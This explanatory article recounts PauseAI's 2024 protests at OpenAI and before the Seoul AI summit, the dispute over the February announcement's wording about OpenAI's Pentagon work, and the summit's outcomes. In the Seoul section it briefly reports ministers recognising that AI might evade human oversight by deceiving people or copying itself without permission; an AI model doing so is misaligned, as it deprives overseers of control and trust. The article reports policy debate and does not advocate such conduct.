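# PauseAI's 2024 protests and how they were received on X

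## PauseAI and AI protest before 2024

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants to halt the training of more powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It held two widely noticed protests in 2024. On 12 February, protesters gathered outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use of its models. On 13 May, a week before an AI summit in Seoul, members protested in about a dozen countries. Both protests set off arguments on the social network X (called Twitter until July 2023) and on related forums. Some of the sharpest doubts came from people who agreed that advanced AI was dangerous.

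### From an open letter to a protest group

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. AI research in general could continue. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no pause followed.

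Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May and took the name from the letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). He had put his job as head of a software firm on hold to do it. In *Safety First*, a profile for WIRED, Meindertsma, then 31, told Meaker (2023) that he cried every other day and that goodbyes to his parents and friends felt as if they might be the last. His public writing was calmer. An article for TIME by Meindertsma and Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform public debate about such dangers, began by noting that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had acknowledged the risk.

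PauseAI made its first request in a press release for a protest in Brussels in May 2023. It asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were ready for it (PauseAI, 2023). It reasoned that companies would not stop on their own, because any that did would lose ground to rivals, so governments had to impose the pause. But governments also have rivals, and none wants to go first. A pause would therefore require an international agreement, which countries usually make at a summit.

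The group later spelled out what the agreement should contain. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all UN member states and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The treaty would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it met any one of three tests:

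- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its expected abilities exceed GPT-4's.

The third test is the loosest, since the proposal does not say whose expectation counts. The agency would also have to approve training runs for models above a much smaller size, for which the proposal gives the example of one billion parameters, so it would license many models that the treaty did not forbid. Inspectors could track the specialised chips, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, would be exempt.

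PauseAI's demand is stronger than the word "pause" suggests. The letter called for a pause of at least six months, but PauseAI wants one that lasts until safety can be guaranteed. If nobody can ever make such systems safe, the group's position is that nobody should ever train them. When the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the participants in a 2023 debate into those who wanted a pause and those who wanted a stop, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told him to put her under "stop", though she prefers the word "pause".

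### Why Elmore turned to protest

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, had worked at a think tank, and had spent years in effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and from which many AI safety workers and funders came. She had heard the arguments about AI risk there for about ten years without working on the problem. In an early 2024 Space, a live audio discussion on X that listeners can join as speakers, she explained what had changed. The recording is available as The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

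Elmore said people in AI safety had always avoided appealing to the public because they believed the public did not understand the issue, and that politicians who heard about it would think them crazy, leaving them with no influence. Then, in April 2023, polls showed strong support for regulating AI. Elmore thought that if the public was already sympathetic, the old reason no longer held and public campaigning was the obvious next step. She expected others in the field to agree, but they were less keen than she thought, so she ended up organising protests herself.

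A YouGov poll of April 2023 put American support for a six-month pause at 69%. A reader of *New survey*, a forum post about the result, pointed out that the question mentioned 1,000 technology leaders who had signed in favour and nobody who was against. The criticism is fair, and a second poll suggests that the wording mattered. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) put support for a temporary pause at 51%, from a sample of 2,444 adults weighted to match the US population. When YouGov reworded its separate question about extinction, the result was almost the same, with 46% at least somewhat concerned.

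So the size of the majority depended a lot on who ran the poll and how they asked. Elmore's argument only requires that the public not laugh, so it doesn't depend on the 69% figure, and even the lower figure is far from what the insiders had expected. She couldn't learn from any poll how many of these people would protest outside an office.

### The protests of 2023

PauseAI's protests were small at first. On 23 May 2023, five people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the company was hosting an event on AI. The group chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a report for Politico, noted one placard against a "10 percent extinction risk". The figure came from a survey PauseAI often quoted, in which half of AI researchers put the chance of superhuman AI ending humanity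 at 10% or more. In its press release, PauseAI asked readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had those odds of crashing.

Fortune calls Brussels the group's first protest, but PauseAI's own list puts it third, a few days after protests at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco. The list also includes protests through the summer at the UN building in New York, in Melbourne, and several times in London. These were also small. Joseph Miller, a software engineer at the time, told the South West Londoner that he remembers only five people at one of the first British protests. For comparison, a London march that PauseAI helped organise in 2026 drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* still called such numbers tiny compared with the city's large protests.

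Elmore's own first protest was on 29 September 2023, at Meta's office in San Francisco. PauseAI's list marks it as not officially the group's. Her quarrel with Meta was specific. The company publishes the weights of its models, meaning the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safety measures. Nobody can recall them afterwards. In her call to the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, Elmore therefore demanded that Meta stop releasing them and take responsibility for harm its AI causes. By her count 25 people came. (Her interviewer in the Space had remembered ten.)

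A more ambitious effort followed three weeks later. PauseAI planned protests in several countries for 21 October, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that the British government had called for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. It wanted to press the delegates to focus on safety rather than growth. Unusually for a campaign announcement, *The International PauseAI Protest*, by Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023), was mostly a list of open questions, such as whether a pause would reduce the risk at all and whether protests would make AI safety a partisan issue (joepio is Meindertsma's username). The three writers were confident only that the current risk was unacceptable.

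That post promised protests in seven countries. *TOMORROW* (Elmore, 2023), published the day before the event, listed seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. In *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, the London organiser Alistair Stewart told Foot (2023) about job losses, disinformation and state surveillance as well as extinction, a wider set of worries than those on the Brussels placard.

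The best description of the San Francisco protest comes from an attendee who commented under *TOMORROW*. About 30 to 40 people turned up, and perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by noticed them over two hours. A fair number took flyers, and some drivers honked in support. But the commenter already knew about 80% of the protesters from the local AI safety and EA scene. The commenter concluded that PauseAI had not yet started a protest movement independent of that scene, and that most of the value lay in the chance of growing into something much larger. Elmore answered that the protests were cheap, at around $2,000 each without her salary. The commenter replied that the protesters' time was worth $100 an hour or more, which would push the real cost past $10,000.

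At a further protest at Bletchley Park on 1 November, PauseAI (2023) urged the delegates to ban the creation of superintelligent AI. The governments there signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma thought the declaration was a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

### What the press wanted

The September protest at Meta was smaller than the one in October but got more coverage. Journalists had almost overwhelmed Elmore in September, so she prepared for the same in October and gave her protesters orange shirts. The October protest got some attention online but much less from the press than she had hoped.

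In the Space she offered several explanations. The Meta protest came first, which made it news. Many journalists already had things they wanted to write about Meta, and the protest gave them an occasion. The story was also easy to follow, because people were standing outside a company's building and asking it to stop. A group in a San Francisco park, in solidarity with groups elsewhere and commenting on a summit in another country, had no such clear opponent. "I have not cracked what makes the media interested," she told The Inside View, and with only two events to compare, she could hardly separate the novelty of the first from the clarity of its target. Still, she decided to hold her next protest at a company's offices, and said she picked OpenAI partly because the press likes a plain conflict.

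### A field that worked from the inside

Campaigners distinguish an inside game, which means seeking change from within companies and government, from an outside game of putting public pressure on them. Many movements use both. In animal welfare, where Elmore had a background, some groups negotiate with meat producers while others picket them. AI safety had relied almost entirely on the inside game. In his 2023 summary of the pause debate, Scott Alexander described EA as long used to working with companies and regulators but less sure it could run protests and campaigns. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that people in the field worried about being taken seriously.

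Elmore thought this had made sense at first. For years nobody could take the subject to a member of Congress without sounding mad, so the only options left were to work on the technical problem and to influence the people building AI. As a result, by 2023 many of the field's leading figures worked for the AI companies, and the two sides socialized with each other. She asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives who "dated and went to parties together". She thought outsiders were baffled that people who believed the technology was so dangerous were helping to make it.

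Elmore said that temperament also put some people in technology off protesting, because they see protest as something for the political left or find a small turnout so embarrassing that they would rather not start. Others struggled with uncertainty. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the forum user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had joined the Meta protest. Miles had carried a sign that read "Careful Now", partly because he couldn't think of anything else he fully believed that would fit on a sign. He found policy so unpredictable that shouting for any one measure felt almost dishonest. Elmore replied that people who see a protest take away a simpler message than a policy, namely that someone finds this unacceptable.

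On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a grantmaker commented under *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* that they planned to attend but were "willing to be talked out of it". One of their reasons for going was that they were less likely than others in similar positions to end up working at an AI company.

### Who was on X, and what survives

Four overlapping groups met on X. The organisers (Elmore, Meindertsma and their volunteers) posted pictures and looked for recruits. Elmore asked supporters who could not attend to put a pause emoji in their usernames. The second group worked at OpenAI and competing laboratories. The third group, safety researchers, studied how to keep AI systems under human control, some in those laboratories and others in universities or nonprofits. The fourth group belonged to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose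 movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible.

PauseAI expected to find most of its supporters outside X. When the interviewer in the Space suggested that approval on X now matters as much as large crowds once did, and that OpenAI's staff would ignore a hundred protesters as long as they had support on X, Elmore partly agreed. She said her main audience was ordinary people, many of them older or Republican, and she doubted that their disapproval would trouble OpenAI's employees much. But those employees used X, as did researchers who might later join them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff publicly supported him there, including safety staff. Anyone who wanted to make jobs at OpenAI less attractive therefore had to argue with these employees and researchers on X.

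Much of that argument is now hard to recover. Few of the posts survive in archives, often only by accident, as when PauseAI (2023) embedded one of its own in a web page about a July protest outside the British Foreign Office. The fullest record of talk on X itself is the Space. Its transcript is rough (it gives the guest's name as "Holly Hillmore") and dates from before the February protest, and the host was on friendly terms with the speaker, although he also pressed her and let a sceptical listener join in. The other sources are posts that other writers quoted and long threads on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI risk. Those threads record safety researchers' doubts in great detail, but much less survives from the e/acc accounts, which argued mostly on X.

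## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

Elmore was already planning a general protest at OpenAI when the company rewrote its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its public services, on 10 January 2024. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list of banned uses without announcing the deletion. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes that day's update only as making the rules clearer and giving "more service-specific guidance".

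Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the old and new versions. The old policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one barred customers from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI therefore still banned weapons work but no longer banned other military uses, such as writing code or processing orders for supplies.

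OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that nobody, including the military, could use the company's technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because weapons depend on the command systems around them. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* gave an example from Ukraine, where data-analysis software had helped artillery crews learn of Russian targets much faster.

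On 16 January, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that the company was developing open-source cybersecurity software with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The work was for a competition to build software that finds and fixes security flaws automatically, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with it. OpenAI had also held first talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought would rule out projects like these. In another statement, quoted by Army Technology, the company said only that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed them.

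### How the demand took shape on X

In the Space that The Inside View recorded, Elmore said the protest would take place on 12 February, as employees left work, and would be about OpenAI amending its "charter" to allow work with militaries. OpenAI had not changed its charter, which is its 2018 statement of its mission and principles.

The mistake made the story much worse for OpenAI. Elmore thought, though she wasn't sure, that employees had voted years earlier to affirm the part about militaries, and that many people had joined the company on that understanding. She planned to use against employees a slogan that staff had posted during the attempt to dismiss Altman, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". She said that if this was no longer their OpenAI, they could leave or agitate from within.

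The host, Michaël Trazzi, asked whether anyone was sure that OpenAI would be making technology for the Pentagon. Elmore said she didn't know the nature of the relationship, and that it might only mean supplying ChatGPT. Trazzi thought it was risky to organise a protest on so little information and was uneasy about making unconfirmed accusations. Elmore asked whether campaigners should wait until they knew for certain, when companies "strategically prevent us from knowing those things". Anyone who campaigns against a secretive company has this problem, but OpenAI had already described the projects to Bloomberg.

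A listener called Max then added that OpenAI was in theory going to provide cybersecurity tools, and that it maintained it would not work on weapons. Max said OpenAI had shown that it would move closer to the military without warning, and worried that if nobody objected, it would learn that it could go a little further.

Trazzi also asked what Elmore would request if she met someone from OpenAI, short of pausing everything. Elmore said such requests felt "very performative", because she knew the company would refuse them, and newspaper articles about them had never brought her a new recruit. She suggested a promise not to make weapons, then remembered that OpenAI had already promised this. Max proposed asking the company to roll back its involvement with the Pentagon, and Elmore called this a great suggestion. It became the protest's "small ask", her term for a specific demand tied to the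 news, as distinct from the "big ask", which is always a pause.

Elmore did not want the protest to depend too much on the news of OpenAI's military client. She thought she had tied earlier protests too closely to current events, with extensive documentation for each. This time people could bring whatever signs they liked, and they only had to want OpenAI, the leading developer, to stop. Reporters would still hear about the military client before the broader demand.

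### 12 February

PauseAI's announcement, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, invited people to OpenAI's headquarters from 16:30 to 18:00. It began with the risk of human extinction. Then, under the heading "Stop working with the Pentagon!", it said that OpenAI had deleted the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, and that TIME had then reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI did not say what the work for the Pentagon was. It demanded that OpenAI end the relationship and accept no military clients, and said that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical boundaries for convenience. In a footnote, PauseAI acknowledged that an earlier version had wrongly called the usage policy a "charter".

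Dozens of people came that Monday evening, according to VentureBeat. PauseAI held the protest with No AGI, a group led by Sam Kirchner, who later co-founded the more confrontational Stop AI. PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that it had done most of the organising.

The two groups disagreed about whether anyone should ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Elmore would accept it once someone could make it safe. Kirchner opposed building it at all, arguing that even a safe AGI would take away the work that gives people meaning. The announcement included this argument under Kirchner's name for it, "the Psychological Threat".

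Both groups openly urged OpenAI's engineers to quit. Elmore told VentureBeat that she would be "so happy" if the company ended its relationship with the military, which she called an important boundary. She said that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but that the board had tried in November and failed, and that the company had now rewritten its usage policy as well. She asked what such policies were for if they did not restrict OpenAI, and concluded that AI companies needed outside regulation. VentureBeat printed no response from OpenAI.

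VentureBeat reported that the Pentagon had become a client of OpenAI, but not what OpenAI was providing. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, a shorter article based partly on VentureBeat's, mentioned cybersecurity and called AGI the protesters' main concern.

### The dispute over accuracy

The next day Mikhail Samin, who had attended with his own sign, published *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) on the EA Forum. He had first objected on 31 January to a post on X in which Elmore said OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, but almost all of the surviving argument took place on the forum.

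Elmore first thought Samin was complaining about the word "charter". She explained that she had quoted the real charter while drafting the press release, and had then started using the word for the usage policy as well. Her proofreaders missed the error. When she noticed it, she corrected the text, tried to find every copy, and told the protesters that changing a usage policy was much less serious than changing the charter. Samin accepted that Elmore had made an honest mistake and fixed it.

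Samin objected to the corrected version because people who read that OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" and then started working with the Pentagon would assume that the work had something to do with war. He had spoken to three protesters who were surprised to learn that it involved cybersecurity and talks about suicide prevention. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because of the announcement, and he thought they might have stayed away had they known. He suggested that a good test for any protest is whether people become more willing to attend as they learn more about the situation, and said that here they became less willing. He still thought the event had mostly gone well, and had encouraged others to go.

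A few surprised protesters, reported by the person making the complaint, are weak evidence. But a commenter called Jason reached the same conclusion from the paragraph alone. Jason pointed out that the word "Then" invited readers to connect the Pentagon contract with the harmful uses in the previous sentence. Jason said that a newcomer who later learned the truth would probably stop listening to PauseAI, and that if the public decides both sides are spinning the facts, most people will do nothing, which benefits the more powerful side. Jason would not call the text deceptive, because that depends on the writer's intent. Jason's comment was the highest rated in the thread.

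Elmore conceded in reply that she had thought about the issue for so long that it had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She also admitted that parts of the text used the charter to accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy, and that she should have removed them when she corrected the word.

She stood by the small ask. She thought OpenAI's starting to work with militaries was worth opposing whichever document had changed, and that cybersecurity was "a foot in the door" for more. She had left out the details because space was limited and extra words make campaigning less effective. That may be a fair defence of a flyer, but the web announcement had room for another clause, since it included Kirchner's argument about the meaning of work and two quotations from Altman.

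Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He argued that a usage policy is a commitment by users and binds the company to very little. LessWrong, for example, could ask users not to send too many automated requests and still make exceptions, because it never promised to turn away those who did. He therefore thought Elmore was wrong to present the change as OpenAI going back on its word. Samin went further and said the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from making weapons for the Pentagon under a separate agreement.

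This is probably right as a point about contracts, and OpenAI's current policy openly allows exceptions for approved partners. Yet Makanju had described the old policy as a blanket ban that seemed to prevent this sort of work. If the policy had no bearing on OpenAI's military work, the company would hardly have needed to change it to "provide clarity", as it told The Intercept. Elmore had good grounds for connecting the deletion with the Pentagon projects but much weaker grounds for calling it a broken promise, especially since OpenAI had refused in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

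Habryka also objected that if he came to support a pause, PauseAI might count him as one more person pressing OpenAI to drop its military contracts, a cause he considered mostly unrelated. He saw little reason to think that working with the military made human extinction more likely. His objection was to the small ask itself, so correcting the wording would not have resolved it.

Elmore answered that the small demand helps get the press interested, while most onlookers only hear "pause AI". The coverage partly supports her, since VentureBeat and The Decoder both gave AGI at least as much attention as the Pentagon. But supporters decide whether to come after reading the announcement, where the demand under the main heading was about the Pentagon.

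Another commenter, JWS, called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup". Samin wanted the EA community to create mechanisms to stop misleading messages before they went out. JWS asked whether Samin expected someone to check every press release, and said that communities enforce their norms by arguing in public, as they were doing. JWS expected the protest's wording to matter less than the quarrel over it. That was probably true of the general public, because few outsiders read the EA Forum. The wording did more harm among people in AI safety. Habryka, who already agreed that AI could be catastrophic and had protested with PauseAI before, gave the messaging as a reason for not attending, though he did not think the fault "super egregious".

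### From cybersecurity to classified systems

Max and Elmore had both predicted that OpenAI's first projects with the Pentagon would lead to larger ones. By October 2024, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) was describing a company that appeared to be "veering into the world of defense". OpenAI later won a $200 million Pentagon contract. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) used records obtained through a lawsuit to show that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the signed contract did not contain the phrase, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

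OpenAI took a much bigger step on 27 February 2026, when it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clause, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". The company said it would not permit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The clause itself is narrower on weapons, forbidding the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control.

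OpenAI said other safeguards would cover the rest. Its models would run only in the cloud, never on the weapons themselves, and its own safety software and security-cleared staff would be involved. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but noted that it did "not address autonomous weapons concerns".

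Max and Elmore were right that the military work would grow. Their fear about weapons is harder to judge, because the usage policy that took effect in November 2026 still bans developing, procuring or using weapons and requires OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose, but also lets the company grant exceptions. There is even less evidence for Max's explanation that OpenAI would go further if nobody pushed back, since some people did push back in 2024 and it went further anyway. Other companies were moving the same way. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found close ties between the military and Anthropic, Google and xAI. Government demand and competition may explain the change better than one deleted phrase.

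The later contracts do not make the 2024 announcement accurate. Its readers needed to know what OpenAI was doing that February, and the work the company had disclosed was on cybersecurity, with talks about veterans. The contracts do support the prediction that Elmore made on the forum but left out of the announcement. If she had written that OpenAI was starting with cybersecurity and would probably go further, Samin would have had little to object to, and the announcement would look farsighted today.

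Protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March over the 2026 deal. They were part of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. Anthropic had just refused to change its own Pentagon contract, saying the new terms could allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and many protesters thought OpenAI should have refused too. Local News Matters (2026) described chalk slogans on the pavement, including "No killer robots". One protester, Niki Dupuis, had seen nothing in the amended deal to show that OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's.

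Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* counted about three dozen people, so turnout was still in the dozens despite the growth in OpenAI's military work. Some protesters could quote details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two. OpenAI had amended the contract the day before, so this protest cannot have caused the change, although the wider backlash may have.

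The protesters also chanted "Quit your job!", the same appeal that PauseAI and No AGI had made two years earlier. There were signs by then that OpenAI had to consider its employees' views. Fortune reported that some staff wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because "they cared about placating employees", though he was a rival and later apologised for the memo's tone. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee who had been building up OpenAI's robotics organisation, left over the deal. Marx (2026) reported for NPR that she planned to take a little time off and then continue working on "responsible physical AI".

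## The May 2024 protests before the Seoul summit

PauseAI had addressed its February demands to a company, but it aimed its next large protest at governments. It called the protests for Monday 13 May 2024, before ministers were due to meet in Seoul on 22 May, the second day of the follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit. According to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024), the group's website said the aim was to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend to be "the adults in the room".

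### The case for a treaty

Meindertsma wanted the ministers to work towards a binding treaty. His group, PauseAI, argued for this before the summit in *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*. PauseAI's main goal in 2023 had been to get one government to hold a summit, and it pointed out that Britain announced one five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. That timing is weak evidence of influence, since some of the early protests drew only five people and far better-known figures were warning about AI that spring.

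PauseAI regarded the Bletchley declaration, signed by all 28 countries attending, as only a first step because it did not require anyone to stop anything. In a statement quoted by KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Meindertsma called for an international treaty and said the people meeting in Seoul were "the only ones who have the power to stop this race".

PauseAI cited two treaties as precedents. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which has begun to recover. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, they banned or restricted long-lived pollutants such as the insecticide DDT. Both treaties show that governments can agree to give up useful products after scientists warn about them.

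They are imperfect models for a pause, though. The chemicals were already in use and scientists could measure the damage, while PauseAI wanted to forbid systems that nobody had built. AI researchers also disagreed about the danger. Gordon (2024) noted in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, a TIME report, that two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought AI might cause human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, firmly disagreed.

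PauseAI doubted that all the delegates would know enough to negotiate. It suggested requiring them to study AI safety before they came, then teaching them for a few days before the treaty talks began. The Seoul meeting was only a two-day "mini summit", and its first day was held online.

In an early draft of its page for the protest, PauseAI told policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wanted the rules to apply before training started, because it is hard to stop a new capability from spreading once it exists. It also repeated its October request that delegates put safety ahead of economic growth. PauseAI thought many companies were frightened but stuck in a race, and it asked companies to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle. This was the easiest request to meet, since a company could agree to it and keep working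 until its rivals stopped too.

### Thirteen countries, fourteen cities

Gordon counted protests in thirteen countries and named six of them: the US, the UK, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI counted fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. Both counts can be right only if one country had protests in two cities, such as New York and San Francisco, and the other twelve had protests in one city each. A meetup group called PEAR also planned a protest in Portland, Oregon, which would have made fifteen. PauseAI's own history, in *About Us*, also gives thirteen countries, but it names the same six in the same order as Gordon, so it may have taken the figure from TIME.

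PauseAI had announced protests in six countries the previous October, so its reach had roughly doubled in seven months, but its crowds had not grown. About 20 people protested in London and about a dozen in San Francisco, where 30 to 40 had come in October and dozens in February. The May protest in San Francisco was on a Monday morning, which probably reduced turnout. The reports give no turnout for other cities.

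The London group stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that would co-host the ministers' meeting in Seoul. A WIRED report, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, described a group of mostly young men still working out their chants. They first demanded safe AI, but hesitated over when they wanted it until someone suggested "Later?" They then conferred and settled on "Pause AI" and "Now!"

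The protesters' reasons varied. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that the way AI companies treated their workers and took other people's work to train their models showed that the companies could not be trusted. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for freelance writing had fallen noticeably since ChatGPT came out, but that she had come mainly because she feared more dangerous systems later. Anthony Bailey thought that the systems people could most easily lose control of were also the most profitable, so companies would build them unless dissuaded.

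In San Francisco, the protesters went back to OpenAI's headquarters. Their signs again appealed to the staff, and one read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." The same day, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a faster version of its main model with new audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face. Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, told KQED that nobody knew how to control the systems that were coming and that there would be "no turning back once we get there". He hoped regulators in Seoul would establish that companies had no right to decide on their own to release ever more capable AI. KQED covered the launch and the protest in a single story, and OpenAI did not respond to it.

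### What survives from X

PauseAI announced the protests on X on 12 May, calling them its second international protest. DailyAI's *PauseAI demonstranten eisen een stop op het trainen van AI-modellen* (2024), the Dutch version of the outlet's article, reproduces the post in translation. Both versions also quote a PauseAI post arguing that "AGI is not inevitable" and that building it requires hordes of extremely well-paid engineers, an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies gamble with its future. The hardware matters most to PauseAI's plan, which relies on keeping track of chips.

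Neither article includes any replies, and few other posts about the day survive, so there is good evidence of what PauseAI told people on X in May but almost none of how they reacted. The Slashdot thread drew 170 comments, but Slashdot is a separate technology forum, and its readers may have reacted quite differently from X users.

### What Seoul produced

On 21 May, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be unacceptable, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This was the closest the summit came to a pause, but the commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them.

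Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, called this arrangement "problematic". Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, said in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* that he had seen no mention of consequences for companies that broke their commitments. Bengio was more positive, telling Tech Monitor that the commitments were an important step towards international governance, though regulation would obviously have to accompany them. More companies had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

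The governments produced three texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration itself. PauseAI had asked delegates to put safety before growth, but the declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and does not rank them.

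The same governments signed a statement of intent to build an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that research and test advanced models. Britain and the US already had institutes, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own. PauseAI had wanted the summit to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The institutes would share research and testing methods, but the statement gave them no power to inspect a company or forbid a training run.

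The ministers' statement of 22 May came closest to PauseAI's fears. Twenty-seven countries and the EU recognised that AI might pose severe risks by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and others to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that China took part in person but does not list it as a signatory. That was a bad sign for a treaty that PauseAI wanted every UN member to join.

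Observers disagreed about how well the summit had gone. Semafor took the much smaller attendance as a sign of "diminishing interest in safety". CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The AI Seoul Summit* that a lower turnout was to be expected at a mini summit and that the growth in safety institutes was a real achievement. Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute called the summit a success in an X thread quoted in the institute's newsletter. The institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, so even people close to the group's cause could be pleased with a summit that did not produce the treaty it wanted.

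None of these sources links the outcome to the protests. The official texts and the British government's press release do not mention them, and CSIS credits the Korean and British organisers with securing the agreement on institutes. The protests took place eight days before the leaders met, probably too late to change texts that governments had been negotiating. At most, they may have made a few officials more aware of the demand for a pause, but there is no evidence of that.

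### Whether to break the law

That month, protesters also argued about whether to go beyond chants and placards by holding sit-ins at AI companies and blocking the doors. PauseAI's rules did not allow such sit-ins. The invitation to the Portland protest told people to follow the group's code of conduct, which requires nonviolence and compliance with the law and asks for "constructive action over doom".

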